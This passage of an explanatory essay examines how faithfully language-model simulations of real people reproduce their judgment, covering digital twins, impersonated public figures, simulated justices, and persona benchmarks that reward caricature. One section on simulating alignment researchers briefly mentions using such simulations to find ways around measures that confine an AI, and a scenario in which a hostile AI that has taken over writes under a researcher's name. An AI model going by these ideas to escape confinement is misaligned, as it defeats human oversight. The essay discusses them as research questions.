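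Park and colleagues' better results come from a newer model, but the information about each person seems to have mattered more. Given the same interviews and survey answers, the open model Qwen3.5-27B scored 69.0 per cent and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 72.8 per cent. Opus scored only 60.4 per cent when given just demographics. With demographics alone, the older GPT-4o's answers were almost as varied as people's, while Opus's had just 70 per cent of the real spread. A newer model's answers can therefore be more uniform than an older one's when it has little information about the person.

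Fine-tuning can make simulated answers vary almost as much as real ones without improving predictions of each person's answers. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the participants' earlier answers, and Ahn and colleagues found that this raised the typical spread from 63 to 93 per cent of the real one. But the model then recovered less than half as much of the question-specific differences between people as it had before fine-tuning.

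Park and colleagues had more success when they fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on other participants' answers to the test questions. The fine-tuned model scored 75.2 per cent when the persona included interviews and survey answers, the highest of any simulation in their study, and 62.2 per cent when it included only demographics. This method requires researchers to ask hundreds of real people the questions first, which is often what they hoped to avoid by using twins.

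## Can a simulation sound like someone and still judge differently?

A pollster can check a digital twin by asking the real person the same question. A reader of a simulated speech usually can't do that and has to judge it by whether it sounds like the person. The simulated Ruth Hallam's answer about the library would pass that check, even though it leans the opposite way from her real view.

### Public figures on *Question Time*

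Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues tested how well such a check works using the BBC programme *Question Time*, on which politicians, journalists and other public figures answer an audience's questions. They reported the main result first in *Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures* (2024) and then in *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original* (2026).

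The study used 520 answers that 112 people gave on the programme in 2020 and 2021. GPT-4 Turbo answered the same questions as those people, using only the first paragraph of each speaker's Wikipedia article as the persona. In June 2024, a representative sample of 948 British adults rated the answers without knowing that any were simulated. Some raters saw a single answer with the speaker's name, some saw the real and simulated answers side by side, and some saw a single answer with the Wikipedia paragraph.

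All three groups rated the simulated answers as more authentic than the real ones. On Herbold and colleagues' scale, where 0 means that neither kind of answer did better and 1 means that the simulated answer was rated higher every time, the difference was 0.55 for the group that saw single answers, 0.28 for the group that saw answers side by side and 0.25 for the group that had the biography. The simulated answers led by much more on relevance and coherence, at 0.82 and 0.84 for single answers.

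When Herbold and colleagues put a random panellist's name and biography on a real answer, raters judged it less authentic. The raters therefore had some idea of who would say what, though a biography may be enough to tell a doctor's answer from a trade unionist's.

Real panellists speak live on national television, and a transcript of live speech can look clumsy beside a prepared paragraph. Raters may have mistaken fluency for authenticity. They may also have compared each answer with the speaker's public image, which models can describe accurately. In Cao and Kosinski (2024), *Large language models and humans converge in judging public figures' personalities*, GPT-4's personality ratings of 226 public figures correlated at 0.76 to 0.87 with human judges' average ratings. A simulation built on a speaker's public image could fit that image better than the real person does. Herbold and colleagues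 did not test this explanation, and the simulations' lead was no larger when raters could see the biography.

The University of Passau, where the research took place, reports at least one exception, Andy Burnham, whose real answers seemed more authentic than the simulated ones. But panellists gave fewer than five answers on average, so a single exception could easily be due to chance.

The simulated answers didn't even match the speakers' style. They rarely used phrases like "I think", had more abstract nouns and a wider vocabulary, and often repeated every word of the question. An existing AI detector distinguished them from the real answers with 89 per cent accuracy. The public's belief that a simulation is authentic is weak evidence that it matches how the person talks, let alone what the person thinks.

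### How often the stance differed

The raters who saw both answers also judged whether the content was the same. They rated about half the pairs as different and about a third as similar. Herbold and colleagues then read a random 50 of the 255 pairs judged different to see whether the two answers took the same side.

| What the two answers did | Pairs out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Both addressed the question and took the same stance | 16 |
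| Both addressed the question and took different stances | 13 |
| Both addressed the question, which didn't require a stance | 5 |
| Only the simulation addressed the question | 14 |
| Only the real speaker addressed the question | 2 |

Among 50 pairs that raters had already found different, 13 (26 per cent) differed in stance. Raters found 49 per cent of all 520 pairs different, so Herbold and colleagues estimate that about 13 per cent of the simulated answers took a different stance from the speaker's. This estimate assumes that none of the other 265 pairs differed in stance, which nobody checked. The sample is also small, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 8 to 19 per cent.

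In the 29 sampled pairs where both the simulation and the real speaker took a stance, they disagreed 45 per cent of the time. This figure leaves out 14 other pairs in which the simulation answered a question that the real speaker had avoided. Politicians often have reasons for not answering, so a simulation that answers for them has made a different decision, even if it guesses their private opinion correctly.

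The authenticity ratings correlated only weakly with similarity of content (−0.16), so simulated answers that departed from what the speaker said did not seem less genuine.

The experiment gave the model limited information, because a Wikipedia paragraph lists a politician's party and offices but few of their positions. A model with the speaker's voting record might have got more stances right. GPT-4 Turbo is also several generations old. Nobody asked the panellists the same question twice, so some of the disagreement may only reflect how much a politician's own answers would differ a month later.

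### The model of Daniel Dennett

People who know the target's work well are harder to fool, but an older experiment shows that they can be misled in the same way. In *DigiDan's "Mistake"* (2025), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel looks back at a model of Daniel Dennett, who was best known for his work on the mind. Schwitzgebel built it in the early 2020s with Anna Strasser, Matthew Crosby and David Schwitzgebel by fine-tuning GPT-3 on 15 of Dennett's books and 269 articles. They asked Dennett and the model ten philosophical questions. The model answered each one four times, and readers tried to pick Dennett's answer out of the five.

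Twenty-five experts on Dennett correctly picked his answers out from a language model's 51 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. Readers of philosophy blogs, 302 of them, did about as well. Ninety-eight people with no particular background in philosophy were close to chance at telling the model's answers from those of "an actual human philosopher".

On two of the ten questions, more experts chose one of the model's answers than chose Dennett's. One was whether we could ever build a robot that has beliefs. Eleven experts chose a simulated answer that said we could and that some robots already had them. Five chose Dennett's real answer, in which he denied that today's smart machines have beliefs and added that the best way to make a robot with beliefs is still to "have a baby".

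The experts had good reason for their choice. In the 1970s and 1980s, Dennett argued that having beliefs just means being something whose behaviour we can predict well by attributing beliefs to it, and he explicitly included chess machines. By the end of his career he was much more sceptical about AI, but only a small part of his writing expressed that scepticism. The model gave his best-known position, and the experts recognised it. This is close to caricature, because the model replaced his current opinion with a signature stance, and its answer seemed more like Dennett than his own did.

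Experts in such a test can recognise an answer only by comparing it with what they know the person has said before. A model can therefore pass by restating or recombining published views, even if it cannot follow the reasoning that would lead the person to a new one. And if the person has changed their mind, experts are less likely to recognise the person's real answer. This makes the test least informative about new questions, where someone would most want a simulated expert's help.

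An expert would not choose an answer that made no sense as Dennett's philosophy, so to pass, the model must still have learned a good deal of its content.

Schwitzgebel suggests that a replica is a snapshot, or an average, of what a person has produced over time. Builders could give recent writing more weight, but he warns that a model that relies too heavily on a little text may produce strange or unstable results. A reader, Aaron Zimmerman, suggested that Dennett had changed his mind by thinking further, so a model would have to question itself to do the same. Unlike newer models, GPT-3 could not reason before answering. But even if a newer model reasoned from Dennett's early books to a new conclusion, that conclusion might well differ from his.

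### Simulated justices and other experts

Lawyers preparing to argue before the US Supreme Court practise with people who play the justices. Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Moot Courts*, tested whether models can play the justices instead. Each model received the facts of a real case, the argument so far and the name of the justice who spoke next, and wrote what that justice would say. Annotators then saw pairs of remarks, some real and some simulated, and chose the more realistic one in each pair.

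The justices' real remarks won 41.1 per cent of their comparisons, counting a tie as half a win. Four of the eight simulators did better, and the best, a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could search the case files and look up voting records, won 55.6 per cent. Zhang and colleagues caution that this doesn't mean the models are better than the justices. They had told the models to probe the lawyer's argument, while real justices also deal with procedure and logistics, which is dull to read. None of the annotators had argued before an appeal court.

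Zhang and colleagues then rewrote the lawyer's last statement so that a justice ought to object. The lawyer either broke courtroom etiquette, made political points that clashed with the justice's known views, or switched to arguing for the opposing side. The best simulators objected to fewer than 40 per cent of the breaches of etiquette. None objected to as many as 10 per cent of the political provocations or changes of side.

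Yet in ordinary exchanges, the simulated justices asked more combative questions than the real ones. They could sound tougher than a real justice but fail to challenge things a real justice almost certainly would, such as a lawyer arguing the other side's case. The provocations were invented, so there are no real replies to compare with.

The simulators also produced a narrower range of questions. To check whether these covered the right legal issues, Zhang and colleagues had each simulator respond to 30 opening statements as each of the nine justices, three times. Five of the eight simulators touched on more than 60 per cent of the issues that came up in the real hearings, but the best fully covered only 41 per cent. Because the researchers pooled the questions of all nine justices, these figures can't show whether the simulation of a particular justice reflected that justice's concerns,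 which would be the better test of judgment. There is some evidence that the simulations differed between justices, since GPT-4o produced a larger share of neutral questions as Chief Justice Roberts than as Justice Alito, which agrees with earlier research on the two.

Other tests have had better results, but they simulated groups of experts. In *FedSight AI*, Hou, Rao and colleagues (2025) simulated the committee that sets US interest rates. The simulated members studied economic data, debated and voted, and predicted the committee's decisions in 2023 and 2024 with 93.75 per cent accuracy, the equivalent of 15 meetings out of 16. Few studies of simulated experts try to predict real decisions. But a simulation can get the committee's decision right while misjudging several of its members, so the accuracy figure doesn't show that any one of them voted as the real person would.

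Pizzochero and Dellaferrera (2025), in *Can Machines Philosophize?*, simulated more than 500 physicists and philosophers of science who had answered a survey about whether science describes the world as it really is. The survey's statements ranged from "Electrons exist" to the claim that physical theories are only tools for prediction. On average, the simulated answers differed from the real ones by only a few per cent. But the simulated experts' views were more coherent than those of the real experts, much as the simulated X users were more consistently partisan than the real ones. A physicist may have a good reason to believe in electrons but think of general relativity as a calculating device, and a simulation that makes those views more consistent fails to reproduce part of the physicist's judgment.

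### New work by a simulated researcher

A model can often find the target's answer to a familiar question in their past writing. This fails when the simulated person has to do new work, as in proposals to use simulations to speed up AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend.

*Project MIRI as a Service*, a proposal that was online by March 2023, is named after the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early alignment organisation. It proposes collecting everything a researcher has ever written, fine-tuning the best available model on it, and repeating this when a better model comes out. The proposal calls this a "poor-man's version of mind uploading". Suggested uses include summarising the institute's research for a newspaper, finding ways around a set of measures for confining an AI, and explaining how a new solution to alignment could go terribly wrong.

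For the newspaper summary, the simulation needs knowledge of existing work and perhaps the researcher's manner, both of which past writing supplies. But to find the flaw in a solution that nobody had thought of before, it must judge as the researcher would on a problem the researcher never encountered.

*Why there is still one instance of Eliezer Yudkowsky* proposes a more ambitious plan, in which teams of hundreds of virtual alignment researchers and a digital version of Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, would run millions of tests on each new model. One commenter, who often asks models to criticise drafts as Yudkowsky, finds that the answers lack his "extreme unique insight" and thinks that a thousand pages of his unedited thoughts might improve the imitation. This is only one user's impression, but it fits what we would expect if a model learns a person's manner and familiar arguments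 more easily than their judgment.

When a simulation sounds like someone but judges differently, the failure could be hard to notice. In an invented example, a researcher is famous for warning that AI systems may deceive the people who oversee them, and a colleague proposes a new safety test whose real problem is a statistical mistake. The researcher would spot the mistake, but a caricature would warn about deception instead, and readers who know the researcher's work would find that reply entirely in character. Hundreds of copies would all leave out the mistake, and their agreement might look like confirmation.

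In *What if we just simulate a bunch of alignment researchers*, the alignment researcher johnswentworth gives a simple argument for simulating researchers: the imitations will do no worse than the researchers would have done, and will do it faster. But this holds only if the imitations are faithful. An exact simulation of a researcher at work would be faithful, but people usually mean asking a model to predict the researcher's future writing, such as a johnswentworth post from 2050. Since the goal is to get ideas that nobody has had yet, the model must go far beyond the text it learned from.

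johnswentworth admits that a simulation could avoid judging differently from the author only if the author became one of those old researchers who repeat themselves for decades. A caricature would then predict the author accurately, but nobody would need the prediction.

According to johnswentworth, a model that predicts too well could also be dangerous. If it predicts that AI will take over the world before 2050, its most likely "johnswentworth post" from that year is one that a hostile AI wrote under that name. Requests for posts from the near future are safer because the model has to extrapolate less from existing writing, but they also produce less that is new for the same reason. Despite these objections, johnswentworth would try the method if human-level AI were about to arrive and nobody had a better plan.

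A capable model may also solve the problem in its own way, whoever it is simulating. The solution would be valuable, but it would not show that the researcher would have reached it, and people might trust it too much because of the famous name. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), scientists judged research ideas that models had derived from their own recent preprints. The paper reports that telling a model to act as a scientist brought only marginal gains.

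### Asking the person

The person being simulated is best placed to notice when the simulation judges wrongly. A commenter on *Project MIRI as a Service* suggested comparing the imitation's answers with the researcher's own and having the researcher rate how good a substitute it is. *Sideloading* describes a way to model a person with a very long prompt, which the builder keeps revising in response to that person's feedback.

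Häyry (2025) gives a small example of what such feedback can catch. In *Do philosophers stand in the way of their own philosophy?*, Häyry interviewed an online simulation of the philosopher Peter Singer. Häyry knows Singer personally and found the answers close to what he expected, but the simulation tended to avoid confrontation at some crucial points. Singer had the same impression. Readers go to Singer in large part for his willingness to press unwelcome conclusions, so avoiding confrontation is more than a fault of tone.

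People may judge simulations of themselves too generously. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, scientists gave higher ratings to ideas that resembled their own, and preferred probable ideas to novel ones. A researcher might likewise approve a simulated answer because it sounds like something they have said. It is safer to have the researcher answer before seeing the simulated answer, or to test the simulation against decisions the model has never seen.

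### Are style and judgment learned together?

One objection is that style and judgment may not be separable in practice. The same text contains a person's conclusions and their phrasing, so a model that learns to predict it has to learn something about both. For example, the model can't predict the end of a speech by Hallam on bus services very well without some idea of whether she would fund them.

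The Dennett model supports this reply, since Schwitzgebel thinks it captured Dennett's content better than his style and lacked the wit of his prose. If style were always easier to learn than content, one would expect the reverse.

*MirrorMind* (2025) tests this more directly, using the publications of 200 scientists. A model sees a scientist's recent papers and has to pick which of ten candidate papers that scientist wrote next. A model wrote the summaries of all ten candidates, so the scientist's own prose could not reveal the answer. Guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time. Two small models were right 37 and 42 per cent of the time, and 49 and 52 per cent when they also had an organised memory of the scientist's earlier work. *MirrorMind* presents this as a measure of a scientist's style, but the models were predicting the scientist's choice of topic. That choice is a judgment,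 and past writing helped to predict it, but it is easier to predict than most judgments because scientists usually stay close to their last subject. The test does not measure whether a model can predict what a scientist would conclude.

Other results suggest that a simulation can get a person's style right but not the substance, or the reverse, so a builder who improves one can't assume the other has improved. In Pagan and colleagues' study, using past posts made simulated social media users sound more like people but brought their replies no closer in meaning to the real ones. The *Question Time* simulations often took the speaker's side without matching the speaker's style.

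How much a simulation's judgment differs from that of the person it sounds like probably depends on how closely the question resembles ones the person has already addressed. Dennett had been writing about minds and machines for decades before anyone asked the model about them, and the best results for digital twins came from interviews that often contained the answer or a basis for inferring it. The evidence that models learn judgment along with style comes almost entirely from questions like these, but the alignment proposals depend on how simulations answer questions that don't resemble earlier ones.

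## What does a persona-consistency score reward?

Herbold and colleagues recruited 948 people to judge simulated answers from one television programme. Few developers can do that each time they change a model, so they often rely on persona-consistency scores from an LLM judge, as Abdulhai and colleagues do. These scores are cheap, and they require no real answers, so developers can use them even for people who don't exist.

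### How PersonaGym grades a reply

*PersonaGym* (Samuel, Zou and colleagues, 2024) is a test of this kind that other researchers still use. The final version, published in November 2025, covers ten models and 200 personas. The personas are one-line descriptions generated by GPT-4o, such as a retired Italian nurse who volunteers in hospice care.

For each persona, GPT-4o picks suitable settings from a list of 150, such as a wedding or a conference, and writes questions that take place there. The questions cover five tasks:

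- **Expected action:** what the person would do in a situation.
- **Action justification:** why the person did something.
- **Linguistic habits:** whether the vocabulary, tone and sentence structure suit the person.
- **Persona consistency:** whether the reply keeps to the description when a question asks about it directly.
- **Toxicity control:** whether the reply stays civil when the question is provocative.

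Two LLM judges, GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, mark each reply from 1 to 5, and the final score is an average. Each judge sees the persona, the question, the reply, the marking criteria and five sample replies, one for each mark. It has to choose the mark whose sample is most like the reply. A language model wrote the samples, so the standard is a model-generated version of what such a person would say.

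On the expected-action criterion, a reply gets a 5 if it contains "the optimal action out of all reasonable actions" and perfectly matches what is expected of the persona. One persona is an aspiring novelist from Mexico City who visits a library to find inspiration. In the sample reply for a 5, the novelist selects books that match the novel's themes, reads them thoroughly and takes detailed notes on narrative technique. In the sample for a 1, the novelist takes random books off the shelves and starts reading. Many real writers find ideas that way, and an accurate simulation of one would get the lowest mark. The digital twins in the Columbia mega-study were unrealistically rational, which this criterion would reward.

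### "G'day, Your Honor"

Samuel and colleagues checked the judges against five people, who scored 1,500 replies from three older models. The judges' overall scores had an average correlation of 0.75 with the people's. But the people used the same rubric as the judges, so the agreement shows only that the judges apply the rubric much as people do. It can't show that a high score means a close likeness, because the personas aren't based on real people.

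One published example suggests that a high score may not mean a realistic portrayal. The persona is an Australian environmental lawyer who argues in court against a company accused of illegal logging. Two models began with "Your Honor" and got 4.0 for linguistic habits. The third began with "G'day, Your Honor" and got 4.5 from both the LLM judges and the human raters. Samuel and colleagues attribute the higher mark to the reply's references to indigenous peoples and its Australian colloquialisms. Few Australian lawyers would greet a judge like that, but the greeting makes the speaker's nationality obvious.

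In a second example, human raters favoured British slang more than the LLM judges did. The persona is a young writer from London describing a painting to a friend. Only one of the three models used British slang, opening its reply with "Hey there, mate!" The human raters gave that reply a 3 and the others a 2, while the LLM judges gave them 4.0, 4.5 and 4.5. Samuel and colleagues conclude that the judges should do more to penalise replies that lack the persona's expected way of speaking. If they did, a simulated Londoner would have to speak in a more stereotypically London way than many real Londoners do to score well.

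PersonaGym's toxicity control score is higher for civil replies whoever the persona is, so an accurate simulation of a rude person would lose marks. The benchmark can therefore reward a reply that combines a strong accent with good manners, which is close to the mixture of caricature and generic chatbot that earlier experiments found.

The test detects some failures well. Claude 3 Haiku, which often refused to play a role, had the lowest overall score, 3.64. But eight of the ten models scored between 4.36 and 4.51, and GPT-4.1 tied with the much smaller Llama-3-8B. Samuel and colleagues take this as evidence that larger and newer models are not necessarily better at adopting a persona. It could also mean that most replies satisfy the rubric, which would leave little room for a better simulation to score higher.

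PersonaGym doesn't measure judgment fidelity, because it has no held-out responses. In *Beyond Recall*, Gulaya (2026) similarly objects that PersonaGym does not test whether a simulation can apply a person's way of interpreting events to new situations. Researchers still use it. *PsyAgent* (2026) reports results on all 200 PersonaGym personas, with a single Llama model as the judge, and acknowledges that this does not remove the judge's bias.

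### Can a judge tell which reply is in character?

A persona-consistency score is also only as reliable as its judge. Li, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do LLMs Understand Personality?* that judges who give one overall mark are too generous to fluent, plausible replies that are out of character. To test this, they gave judges a personality profile, such as "high agreeableness", and a reply to rate from 1 to 5.

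The easy version compares each correct pairing of profile and reply with a pairing in which the profile is the exact opposite. GPT-5.4 rated the correct pairing higher 97 per cent of the time. The hard version compares the correct pairing with two wrong ones, one with a reply written for a different trait and one with a different trait's profile. GPT-5.4 rated the correct pairing above both only 45 per cent of the time, or 47 per cent when it first considered three aspects of the reply. Human annotators reached 75 per cent on a sample of 50 cases.

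These figures understate how well the judges do, because a tie counts as a failure and ties are common on a five-point scale. When each pair of ratings counts separately and a tie counts as half a win, GPT-5.4 scores 79 per cent and the annotators 90.5 per cent. Some ties may also be right. In one hard case, a friend congratulates a highly agreeable author on finishing a book. The reply labelled correct is full of gratitude, and the one labelled wrong, written for an extravert, offers thanks and an invitation to dinner and drinks, but an agreeable person could easily send either.

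The scores also depend on details unrelated to the simulation. Li, Wei and colleagues found that results changed noticeably when they used a different judge or replaced the five-point scale with a seven-point one. A score of 4.5 in one study may therefore not mean the same as 4.5 in another.

Their alternative, PRISM, asks a model about three aspects of a reply: what it tries to do, how it relates to the other person, and how it uses language. For each aspect, the model divides its probability between three options. For an agreeable person's way of relating to others, option A is "warm, accommodating, and harmony-managing", B covers replies that are weakly marked, flat or generic, and C is blunt. The score is the average probability of A:

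score = (A for task + A for stance + A for style) / 3

With a small open model, PRISM picks the correct pairing in 68 per cent of the hard cases, although its lead over GPT-5.4 shrinks to about two points when ties count as half a win. But being better at recognising a trait isn't the same as judging how strongly the person would show it. Suppose the model gives a plain reply a 20 per cent chance of being A on every aspect and a gushing reply a 95 per cent chance. The replies score 0.20 and 0.95, even if the real person usually writes plain ones. No option covers a reply that is warmer than the person would be.

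*Spotting Out-of-Character Behavior* (2025) instead scores each sentence separately and discards any that contain too little information about personality. A plain reply such as Ruth Hallam's "Hardly anyone comes in on a Monday" might be discarded, so it would not lower the score. But the score also could not show that a simulation has too few such sentences. The check against human judgment has a similar limit, because annotators chose which of two sentences expressed a trait more strongly, not which was more like a particular person.

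### Missing catchphrases

Invented personas and personality traits leave out much of what matters in simulating a real person. In *From Memory to Behavior*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) worked with six financial influencers on a Taiwanese investment forum, with their consent. Their system has a model read an influencer's past replies to followers and extract three kinds of notes: facts, speaking style, and typical reactions to situations such as praise or hostility. The instructions for extracting speaking style mention verbal tics and catchphrases. When a follower posts a new comment, the system adds the three most relevant notes of each kind to the prompt.

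The LLM judge, GPT-4.1, looks for flaws in the simulated reply and rates the severity of each from 1 to 5:

score = 100 − 5 × (total severity), with a minimum of 0

The listed flaws for speaking style include missing catchphrases and "style dilution", where a reply has no obvious errors but lacks the person's distinctive rhythm or warmth. The list does not include overusing a catchphrase. If the judge gives a plain reply a severity of 3 for both missing catchphrases and style dilution, the reply scores 70. Adding the catchphrase could raise the score to 100.

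The judge has some protection against this. Its input includes the influencer's real reply, it can add flaws that aren't on the list, and it counts a missing catchphrase as a flaw only where the context calls for one. But under its instructions, it must also accept anything in the notes about the influencer, so a habit recorded there is hard to mark as a mistake, however often the simulation repeats it.

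The test set makes recognisable behaviour look more common than it is. Peng, Zhang and colleagues had a model rate how much of the influencer's personality each real reply showed, with catchphrases, strong emotion and slang raising the rating. They then sampled up to 50 replies from each of three rating levels. For one influencer, the highest level made up 13 per cent of real replies but a third of test replies. This sampling gives the test more variety, but it also lets a simulation that is always in character do better on the test than it would on the forum.

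One of the paper's examples of success shows that an exaggerated reply can be judged a good one. A follower dismissed an influencer's stock tips as hindsight. The real influencer answered, "Then you don't need to read my post." The simulated influencer answered, "I'll feel much better once you start losing money in the stock market." Peng, Zhang and colleagues present this as a match because both replies are sarcastic retorts, although the simulated one is much nastier.

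People who knew one of the influencers also struggled to recognise the real replies. Nine colleagues who had worked with that influencer for years ranked sets of three replies, each including the real one, by how closely they resembled what the influencer would write. Peng, Zhang and colleagues excluded anyone who ranked the real reply last more than 30 per cent of the time, slightly below the third expected from guessing. This rule excluded six of the nine. The remaining three ranked the system's replies as high as the real ones. With only ten comparisons and three judges left, the results are weak evidence that the system is accurate, but they suggest that a real reply often contains little that identifies its author.

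### Stereotypes can make a simulation consistent

Other scores measure whether a simulation keeps giving the same impression. In *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025) gave five open models personas defined by mood, occupation, personality or politics. The models answered surveys, wrote essays and social media posts, and held short conversations. GPT-4o then labelled each piece of writing on all four characteristics, including the ones the persona didn't mention.

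They measured consistency with entropy, which is low when the labels agree and high when they are mixed. If *P* is the share of replies with each label, then:

entropy = −(sum of *P* × log *P*) / log(number of possible labels)

A simulation that sounds happy in every reply has an entropy of 0, which counts as perfectly consistent. The entropy rises to 0.47 if it sounds happy in nine replies out of ten, and to 0.72 if it sounds happy in eight. Most people who call themselves happy have bad days, so an accurate simulation of such a person would look inconsistent.

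Neutral replies also worsen a simulation's score. Reusens and colleagues divide them evenly among the possible labels because, they argue, a consistent persona should be noticeable. Suppose a model simulates a left-wing person and answers ten questions about music. If four answers sound left-wing and six don't mention politics, the ten count as seven left-wing answers and three right-wing ones, which gives an entropy of 0.88. The simulation could reach 0 by making every answer about music sound left-wing. This would be caricature by Cheng and colleagues' definition, because the persona would overshadow the topic.

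One of the three sources of consistency that Reusens and colleagues identify is the persona itself, since models told to be happy mostly sound happy. Another is stereotypes. Happy personas came across as extraverted, while sad ones seemed more introverted, less conscientious and less open to new experiences. In the model they examined most closely, every occupation produced an extravert except the economist. Nothing in the prompt called for an introverted economist, but a model that produces one every time gets a good consistency score for extraversion. The score would be just as good if the model were accurately portraying an economist who really is introverted.

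The third source of consistency is the model's default personality. Unless instructed otherwise, the models tended to sound happy, agreeable and conscientious. A high score can therefore come from a caricature, a stereotype or a bland chatbot, and each needs a different remedy.

### Why a recognisable reply is often an exaggerated one

Some of these problems come from particular rubrics, and better instructions might fix them. But any score that measures how recognisable a reply is will favour exaggeration.

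Suppose Hallam uses her slogan in 10 per cent of her replies to reporters, and other councillors use it in 1 per cent of theirs. A natural way to score how strongly a reply points to Hallam is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the reply is if it comes from her with how probable it is if it comes from someone else. Taking the natural logarithm lets us add up or average the scores:

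reply with the slogan: ln(0.10 / 0.01) = 2.30

reply without the slogan: ln(0.90 / 0.99) = −0.10

A score above zero points to Hallam, and a score below zero points to another councillor. Nine tenths of her real replies omit the slogan, so they score slightly below zero. A simulation that uses the slogan as often as she does averages 0.1 × 2.30 − 0.9 × 0.10, or 0.14, while one that uses it in every reply averages 2.30.

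We can instead score the simulation by how well it predicts Hallam's real replies. For each reply, the simulation outputs a probability that she will use the slogan. Its log score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what she actually did. The log score is never above zero, and closer to zero is better.

| How often the simulation uses the slogan | Average likelihood-ratio score | Expected log score on real replies |
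|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.07 | −0.47 |
| 10% | 0.14 | −0.33 |
| 50% | 1.10 | −0.69 |
| 90% | 2.06 | −2.08 |
| 100% | 2.30 | minus infinity |

The likelihood-ratio score keeps rising as the simulation uses the slogan more, while the log score is best when usage is exactly 10 per cent. The log score penalises a simulation for being too bland as well as for exaggerating, and the penalty is infinite if the simulation is certain of something and wrong.

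The same thing happens with features that vary by degree. Suppose Hallam's sentences average 10 words and other councillors' average 20, and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5. A 10-word sentence then has a likelihood-ratio score of 2, and a 5-word sentence has a score of 4. The shorter sentence scores higher because it is further from the other councillors' average, although Hallam writes 5-word sentences less often than 10-word ones.

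An LLM judge doesn't calculate likelihood ratios, and it might mark down an obvious parody. None of the studies above tested this by giving the judge versions of the same reply with more and more signature features. But if a judge's only information about Hallam is that she is the councillor who fights parking charges, it can't determine that she brings them up in only one answer out of five.

People recognise faces in a similar way. In *Identification and Ratings of Caricatures*, Rhodes, Brennan and Carey (1987) used a computer program to exaggerate the differences between line drawings of familiar faces and an average face. People identified the caricatures faster than the accurate drawings, though not more accurately, and judged a mild exaggeration to be the best likeness. The effect was smaller when Benson and Perrett (1991) used photographs in *Perception and Recognition of Photographic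 Quality Facial Caricatures*. People prefer only limited exaggeration, perhaps because they have seen the real face many times. An LLM judge given only a one-line persona has no comparable knowledge of the person.

Stereotypes may form in a similar way. Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016), in *Stereotypes*, propose that people judge how typical a characteristic is of a group by comparing how common it is in the group with how common it is elsewhere. We think of the Irish as red-haired because about 10 per cent of them are, compared with about 1 per cent of people worldwide. The figures and the mistake are the same as for Hallam's slogan. Red hair is a good clue that somebody is Irish, but most Irish people don't have it.

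Bordalo and colleagues say that such a stereotype has a "kernel of truth" because it exaggerates a real difference. This account fits the simulated Democrats and Republicans, who disagreed in the right direction but about twice as much as real ones. It doesn't explain stereotypes with no truth behind them, such as a simulated Hallam who is baffled by computers.

### The exceptions to someone's usual opinion

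Comparing a simulation's opinions with the person's real ones helps with this problem, but simple accuracy can still favour a simulation that is too consistent.

Suppose Hallam votes against the council leader in 80 votes out of 100 and with the leader in the other 20. A simulation that always votes against the leader agrees with her 80 per cent of the time. A simulation that votes against the leader in a random 80 per cent of votes agrees with her only 68 per cent of the time on average (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). The first simulation is a caricature of an opposition councillor, but it is more accurate than the second, which opposes the leader as often as Hallam does.

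The random simulation should score lower, because its predictions contain no information about when Hallam makes an exception. But accuracy can also penalise a simulation whose predictions do contain some. Suppose a third simulation predicts 20 exceptions and gets 8 right, twice as many as chance would produce. The other 12 are ordinary votes that it gets wrong.

| Simulation | Agreement with Hallam | Exceptions identified |
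|---|---|---|
| Always votes against the leader | 80% | 0 of 20 |
| Makes 20 exceptions at random | 68% | about 4 of 20 |
| Makes 20 exceptions with some insight | 76% | 8 of 20 |

The third simulation would have to get more than half of its predicted exceptions right to be more accurate than the caricature, which never predicts any. A developer who chose the most accurate simulation would pick the caricature.

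But most of the information about Hallam's judgment is in the exceptions. Anyone who has read a newspaper profile of her can guess that she will oppose the leader. The leader would want a simulation to find out which proposals she might support, and the most accurate of the three is useless for that. Daniel Dennett's scepticism about AI late in his life was an exception of this kind.

Making a simulation less consistent therefore isn't a solution in itself. Longer life stories made Bang and colleagues' simulated voters follow the party line less closely, but mostly moved them from the first row of the table towards the second rather than the third.

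### When the score becomes the goal

The pattern is an example of Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s that statistical regularities tend to break down when policymakers rely on them for control.

In the slogan example, using the slogan more often improves both the likelihood-ratio score and the prediction of Hallam's replies between 1 and 10 per cent. Above 10 per cent, Hallam's real rate, the score keeps improving but the predictions get worse. A study of weak simulations could therefore find that recognisability and accuracy rise together, and developers who relied on that finding would make their simulations worse once they passed the person's real rate.

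Persona-consistency scores are useful up to that point. They can show when a model refuses the role, forgets the person's job or contradicts itself, and fixing these faults usually makes the simulation more accurate. But a score of 4.8 isn't necessarily better than 4.5 when nobody knows what the real person would score. Some of Nudo and colleagues' simulated partisans, for example, scored higher than the real ones.

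### Which scores avoid the problem?

A score avoids this problem if a simulation does best by matching the person rather than by differing as much as possible from everyone else. The log score has this property because its expected value is highest when the stated probabilities match the real frequencies. Statisticians call such a score a proper scoring rule.

The log score also rewards insight into exceptions. Suppose a simulation gives an 80 per cent chance that Hallam will oppose the leader in every vote. Its expected log score is −0.50, which falls to −0.64 if it overconfidently gives 95 per cent each time. The simulation with some insight could give a 60 per cent chance of opposition in the 20 votes it flags as likely exceptions and 85 per cent in the other 80. Those are the true frequencies, and it would score −0.47, better than either. It ranked below the caricature on accuracy only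 because it had to give a definite answer for each vote rather than a probability.

Comparing how often a simulation and the real person show a habit also catches exaggeration. If Hallam uses her slogan in 10 per cent of replies and the simulation uses it in 70 per cent, the simulation is off by 60 percentage points, however recognisable it is. But a simulation could use the slogan at the right rate in replies where Hallam wouldn't, so this comparison cannot replace a test on individual replies.

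Researchers can make a consistency score a fairer test by scoring real people the same way, as Nudo and colleagues did. *PICon* (2026) asks simulated people 50 interview questions and compares their consistency with that of 63 human participants. These participants are not the people being simulated, so the comparison can show that a simulation is unusually consistent for a human, but not that it is too consistent for the person it simulates.

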